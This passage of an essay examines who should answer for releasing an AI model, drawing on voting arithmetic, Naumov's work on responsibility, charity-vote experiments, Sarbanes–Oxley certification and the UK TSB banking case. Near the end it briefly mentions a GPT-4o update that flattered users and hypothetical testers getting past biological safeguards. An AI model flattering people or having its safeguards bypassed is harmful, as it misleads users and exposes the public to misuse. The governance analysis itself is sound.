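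The price of a single owner is accuracy. Suppose each person judges a model correctly 80% of the time, independently of everyone else.

| Rule | Chance of releasing a dangerous model | Chance of holding back a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| One owner decides | 20% | 20% |
| Two owners must both approve | 4% | 36% |
| Four votes out of seven | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| All seven must approve | About 0.001% | 79% |

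A majority vote makes blame hardest to assign, but on these assumptions it best balances the two mistakes. It loses that advantage if all seven members rely on the same staff report, because every rule in the table then fails 20% of the time. A single owner can also recover some accuracy by asking six colleagues before deciding.

Requiring two owners to approve, as Anthropic's policy seems to, makes it clear who caused a release and guards against one careless person. But *Shifting normative beliefs* (2022) reports an experiment with games in which a sender could treat a receiver badly, and adding a second sender made this seem more acceptable to everyone, including the receivers, provided the second sender took an active part in the decision. Two owners who must both approve a release are each taking an active part, so each should write down a view before hearing the other's.

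### What does the mathematics of responsibility recommend?

Naumov's 2026 AAAI paper, *Responsible Mechanism Design*, proposes designing decision procedures so that individuals are accountable for the results, much as economists design auctions and voting rules to be fair or efficient. It keeps the strict standard that people are responsible if they could have guaranteed a different outcome, but also counts as responsible anyone whose action made the bad outcome certain. A procedure has a gap if nobody is responsible for some bad outcome, and diffusion if two or more people can be responsible for the same one.

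In Naumov's example, the president must authorise a launch of American nuclear missiles, and then two officers must turn their keys at the same moment. All three are responsible for a launch because each could have prevented it, although none could have brought it about alone. Responsibility is therefore diffused among them, but there is no gap in which nobody is responsible.

These definitions give an odd result for the 6–1 vote. If the members vote simultaneously, nobody is responsible, just as with X, Y and Z. If A to F approve aloud in alphabetical order, D's approval makes the release certain, so D alone is responsible. Naumov recommends having people act in order as one of the most effective ways to close a gap. That does close the gap here, but only by making whoever votes fourth responsible.

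The proposal builds on Naumov and Tao's theorem that avoiding gaps requires letting one person decide alone at some point, which they call an elected dictatorship. In their work on diffusion, they also found that when people act in turn and see what the others have done, only an elected dictatorship ensures that no two of them are ever responsible for the same outcome. The American system for passing laws allows such shared responsibility. When the president vetoes a bill and Congress does not override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's failure because each could have made it law.

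A company need not be as strict as the theorem about gaps, which also requires someone to be responsible when a model is not released, and excludes people who guaranteed an outcome rather than failing to prevent it. If the company only needs someone to be responsible for harmful releases, joint approval by two owners leaves no gap. It still leaves diffusion of responsibility, which Naumov thinks is generally undesirable because people can blame one another in a circle.

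In a later paper, Mohsen and Naumov treat the same overlap as protection. They define "peer k-oversight" as a procedure in which at least *k* people are responsible for every harmful outcome. With two-oversight, a single rogue member cannot cause harm unless someone else also fails to prevent it. They prove that if the decisions can be divided in a way that achieves this, they can also be divided among only *k* people and still achieve it. A company that wants two responsible people therefore needs only two people with the right powers, and the other five committee members add nothing in this respect.

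These definitions do little to show whether the allocation is fair. Naumov discusses the Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg, in which the autopilot passed control to the human driver shortly before the collision. The proposed remedy for diffusion of responsibility is to let the driver decide when to take over, which would make the driver solely responsible for such a collision. But the driver was already the only one the courts held criminally liable, and a clearer procedure would have made that easier to defend without giving the driver any more time to brake. A company could put a middle manager in the same position by naming them "release owner" without giving them the power to move a launch date. To avoid being a scapegoat, an owner needs the authority to refuse a release, staff to check the evidence and enough time to read it.

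Naumov also points out that people are not responsible for failing to prevent harm if they did not know which action would prevent it. Hiding information from someone can therefore remove their responsibility. An executive might benefit from this, so naming an owner does little good unless the owner is also required to know the relevant information.

### Does unanimity make people more careful?

Giving every member a veto also solves the problem of causation, because each approval is then necessary. This rule looks the safest in the table, where it almost never lets a dangerous model through, but those results are based on the assumption that people vote the same way whatever the rule.

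In *Moral transgressions by groups*, Feess, Kerzenmacher and Muehlheusser (2021) tested whether they do. They recruited 4,680 people in the United States online and put them in groups of three. Each group voted on whether to take $1.50 set aside for Make-A-Wish, a charity for seriously ill children, and split it equally. Taking the money required one, two or three votes, depending on the group.

In the simplest version, 360 people voted simultaneously. When one vote was enough, 67% voted to take the money. This rose to 73% when the group needed two votes and 79% when it needed all three, though only the difference between one vote and three was statistically significant. This may be partly because, when fewer than three votes were needed, a person could vote no and still profit from the others' votes.

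To rule out that explanation, the researchers asked one member of each group how they would vote given each possible number of yes votes from the other two. They then looked only at the case where that member's vote would be decisive. The pattern became stronger: 49% took the money when one vote was enough, 63% when two were needed and 78% when all three were. Although these members knew that the charity would lose the money only if they voted yes, they were much more willing to do so when two others had already agreed.

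A further version replaced the other two members' votes with random ones, so that the deciding member could no longer share responsibility with them. The figures were then 50%, 57% and 67%, compared with 51%, 63% and 78% in an otherwise identical version with real votes. Sharing responsibility explains some of the effect, and a wish to agree with the group seems to explain the rest. Even when one member's vote was enough to decide the outcome and the colleagues' votes did not count, 50% took the money if neither colleague wanted to, and 65% if both did. Feess and colleagues compare this to one person who collects opinions and then decides, which is roughly the position of OpenAI's CEO.

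Unanimity is still no worse than a majority vote. If the three votes in the simplest version were independent, a group would take the money 96% of the time when it needed one yes vote, 82% when it needed two and 49% when it needed three. Unanimity therefore still protected the charity, but much less than someone designing the rule would have expected, because the figure would have fallen to 30% if people had kept voting yes at the original 67%.

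The participants knew they were taking money from a charity, for 50 cents each, and they did not meet or give reasons. Members of a release committee face a harder question and may sincerely disagree about it, so the percentages will not apply to them. The same tendency might still appear, especially if members sign one after another and the last one can already see six signatures.

Giving several members a veto can also tempt each of them to leave the objection to somebody else. Campos-Mercade (2022), in *When are groups less moral than individuals?*, studied situations in which one person's sacrifice is enough to produce the moral outcome, as one member's refusal is here. A person alone is more likely than a group to produce that outcome if most people are moral, but less likely if most are not. A company that has chosen conscientious members might therefore gain nothing by giving more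 of them a veto.

Accountability can also make members decide defensively. If an inquiry will question them only about the models they released, refusing is always the safer choice for them. Members should therefore have to give reasons for refusals too. When an objection is wrong, a veto that only delays a release does less damage than one that blocks it.

### What should members have to sign?

A recorded vote shows how each member voted but not what they knew. If members must also write down what they read, what worried them most and why they still approved the release, an inquiry can distinguish a member who questioned the word "probably" in the report from one who never opened it.

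American law has made individual executives answerable for company reports since 2002, when Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The chief executive and finance chief of a listed company must sign a certification with each annual and quarterly report. It states that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no materially false statement, and that they have evaluated the company's controls over the information in it. An executive who certifies a report knowing that it breaks the rules can be imprisoned for up to ten years, or up to twenty if they do so wilfully.

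A signature proves who signed, but prosecutors still have to prove what the signer knew. Richard Scrushy, who ran the healthcare company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the Act. All five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to crimes connected with its accounting fraud, but Scrushy denied knowing about the fraud, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

Evidence on the wider effects is mixed. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, found that investors hardly reacted to the first certifications, while Hirtle (2006) found that the share prices of certifying bank holding companies rose. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found that after the Act, companies manipulated profits less through their accounts and more through real business decisions, such as cutting research spending. The Act changed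 much else, so nobody can attribute all this to the signatures. But an AI company should expect something similar, because if members sign for the results of one test, staff will have a reason to work on that test and neglect dangers it does not cover.

A useful release certificate would list facts, including which version of the model the testers had, how long they had it, what they failed to stop and what nobody tested. A statement that the model is safe is a forecast, and if it proves wrong, the signer can always say they believed it.

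Requiring written reasons also discourages candour. A recorded doubt protects a member who dissented, but it can hurt one who approved, because "I was worried about the filter" is evidence that they saw the risk. Members who expect a prosecutor to read their notes may write nothing, or let a lawyer write for them. The company can reduce this problem by asking every member for the strongest argument against their own view, so that recording doubts becomes routine. It cannot remove the problem, because a court may still demand the notes.

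### What has Britain's regime for bankers achieved?

Britain went further than requiring signatures. Since 2016, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime has required regulators to approve senior bankers before they start work. Each banker has a written statement of responsibilities and must take "reasonable steps" to make sure their part of the business follows the rules.

One of the few cases under the regime concerns a launch decision. In April 2018 TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved to a new computer platform over a weekend. Online, mobile and telephone banking suffered failures, and the disruption affected all 550 branches. Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer, was responsible for the bank's dealings with the supplier that built and ran the platform. Shortly before the move, he had attested that the supplier was ready and that the bank could rely on the supplier's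 letter saying so.

The letter did not justify that confidence. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023), it consisted partly of "forward looking statements of good intention or expectation" rather than facts. Some tests were still unfinished when the supplier wrote it, and subcontractors had attached caveats to their assurances. Abarca did not check whether the supplier had examined those assurances critically, and the board's papers did not include the letter. The regulator fined Abarca £81,620, after a discount for settling. The bank's fine, which the Bank of England puts at £48.65 million, was about 600 times as large.

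Abarca's breach was the failure to take reasonable steps. The regulator added that this failure had contributed to the disruption, but it did not have to prove that the systems would have worked if Abarca had asked more questions. It did not have to show that Abarca was reckless about the launch either, and it acknowledged that Abarca had been instrumental in postponing an earlier date. Under such a regime, a member who approved a model because it was "probably adequate" would face much the same questions, and the vote count would hardly matter.

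Such cases are rare. In nearly five years, the regime produced 34 investigations by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the other main regulator, and one successful enforcement action, according to Sheen's *SM&CR sparks just one enforcement action in nearly five years*. In *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*, Macfarlanes counted 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022 and expected more fines within two years. The TSB case was the first for breaching the rules specific to senior managers, according to Linklaters' *PRA takes the UK's first enforcement action*. In March 2026, lawyers were still waiting for a "really instructive case", according to Latham & Watkins' *Impactful Deterrence and Doing the Right Thing* (2026).

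More cases against individuals may be coming. Latham & Watkins report that six of the 23 cases the FCA opened between June and December 2025 concern only individuals. AML Intelligence puts such cases at under 1% of new matters, so the two sources are probably counting different things. Regulators say the regime has worked better as a deterrent than as a source of fines. That may be true, but the low number of fines isn't evidence for it, since a regime that deterred nobody could also produce few fines.

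The government is now loosening the rules. Firms are most annoyed by having to certify many less senior staff as fit for their jobs every year. In the UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), several respondents to a consultation said the certificate had become a formality. Many respondents were firms that pay for the system, but regulators seem to agree. In October 2026 they proposed ending formal certification for about 139,000 people, and the FCA estimated the proposals would save firms £229.9 million a year, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026).

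Senior managers will keep their personal duties, although firms could make some senior appointments by notifying the regulator, without its prior approval. Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* reports lawyers' warnings that this could let in unsuitable people. Some respondents to the government also feared that cutting too many senior roles would leave gaps or overburden the people who remained. The British experience suggests that an AI company would do better to give a few people real duties than to make hundreds sign annual forms.

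### Fixing the standard before the tests

A standard such as "probably adequate" leaves members to decide how much risk is too much when the launch date is already close. The company could set the limit before testing starts, for example by ruling out a release if testers get past the biological safeguards in more than 1% of attempts. Members who approved a model whose safeguards failed in 3% of attempts could not then call it a close judgement, though they would have a good defence if the model had met the limit and the limit was sensible.

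A precise standard can still be a bad one. A safeguard that fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 100 attempts without failing, so it could easily pass a small test. New dangers will have no threshold, just as OpenAI had no test for flattery when it updated GPT-4o. A company could also change its thresholds the week before a launch, so someone should have to sign and explain each change, and a new threshold should not apply to a model that staff have already begun to test.

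### The seven members vote again

A release body can combine these rules by keeping all seven members but giving them different jobs. A runs the product, and B is a safety officer whom only the board can dismiss. The other five review the evidence.

| Rule | Difficulty it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A and B must both approve a release | Causation | More safe models held back |
| C to G each certify the facts on one subject | Knowledge | Time, and pressure to neglect whatever nobody certifies |
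| All seven write an overall view before they meet | Proof | Less candour |
| Any reviewer can delay a release by two weeks and send an objection to the board | Dissent | Some pointless delays |
| The company sets the standard before testing, and A and B must sign any exception | Knowledge | The standard may be wrong |
| A and B must renew their approval every month | Proof, after harm appears | More paperwork |

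In a rerun of the 6–1 case, C, who covers biological misuse, has to certify results instead of writing "probably adequate". Testers got past the safeguards in six of 200 attempts, or 3%, which exceeds the 1% standard. Six members still favour release, but G's objection delays the launch for two weeks and goes to the board in G's own words. A and B then sign an exception, the company releases the model, and someone uses it to hurt people.

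Neither A nor B can still say that the release would have happened anyway. Each approval was necessary, so each passes even the but-for test. Both also signed a document showing that the model had missed the standard by a factor of three, so neither can claim not to have known. They may still have a good answer, such as that all six successful attempts required a specialist's skills and the model was about to speed up work on a vaccine. The new procedure requires them to give that answer and lets others check whether they believed it at the time.

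C answers for the figures and has done the job if they were accurate. D, E and F no longer authorise anything, though their support may have made A and B more comfortable about approving, as the experiment with the charity suggests. If D never opened the report, D's written view will probably show it, and D will answer for neglecting the job but not for the release.

The same problem arises on the board, where nine directors who ignored G's objection could each still blame the other eight. The company can avoid this by naming one director who must reply to every objection in writing and who can extend the delay until the full board meets.

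It may be hard to find a good person for B's job, because B would take much of the blame for a disaster and get little credit for a year without one. *The Effects and Unintended Consequences of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on the Supply and Demand for Directors* (Linck, Netter and Yang, 2009) found that after the Act, directors' pay rose, their insurance premiums doubled, and boards grew larger. Companies evidently still found directors, but had to pay them more. An AI company could likewise pay B well and cover the legal costs of honest mistakes, but it should not promise to cover those of dishonest conduct. The board should review B's refusals as well as B's approvals, because otherwise B will have a strong incentive to refuse.

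Company rules alone cannot make A or B legally liable. They would answer to the board, which could dismiss them, and to a court only as far as existing law allows. The board would be a weak check if A were also the CEO and had chosen most of the directors. A regulator with powers like those in the TSB case would be more independent and could examine the signed documents.

A month after the release, A and B review the first reports of injuries and decide whether to renew their approval. The model goes offline unless both sign again, whereas under the old procedure it would have stayed online without any further decision.
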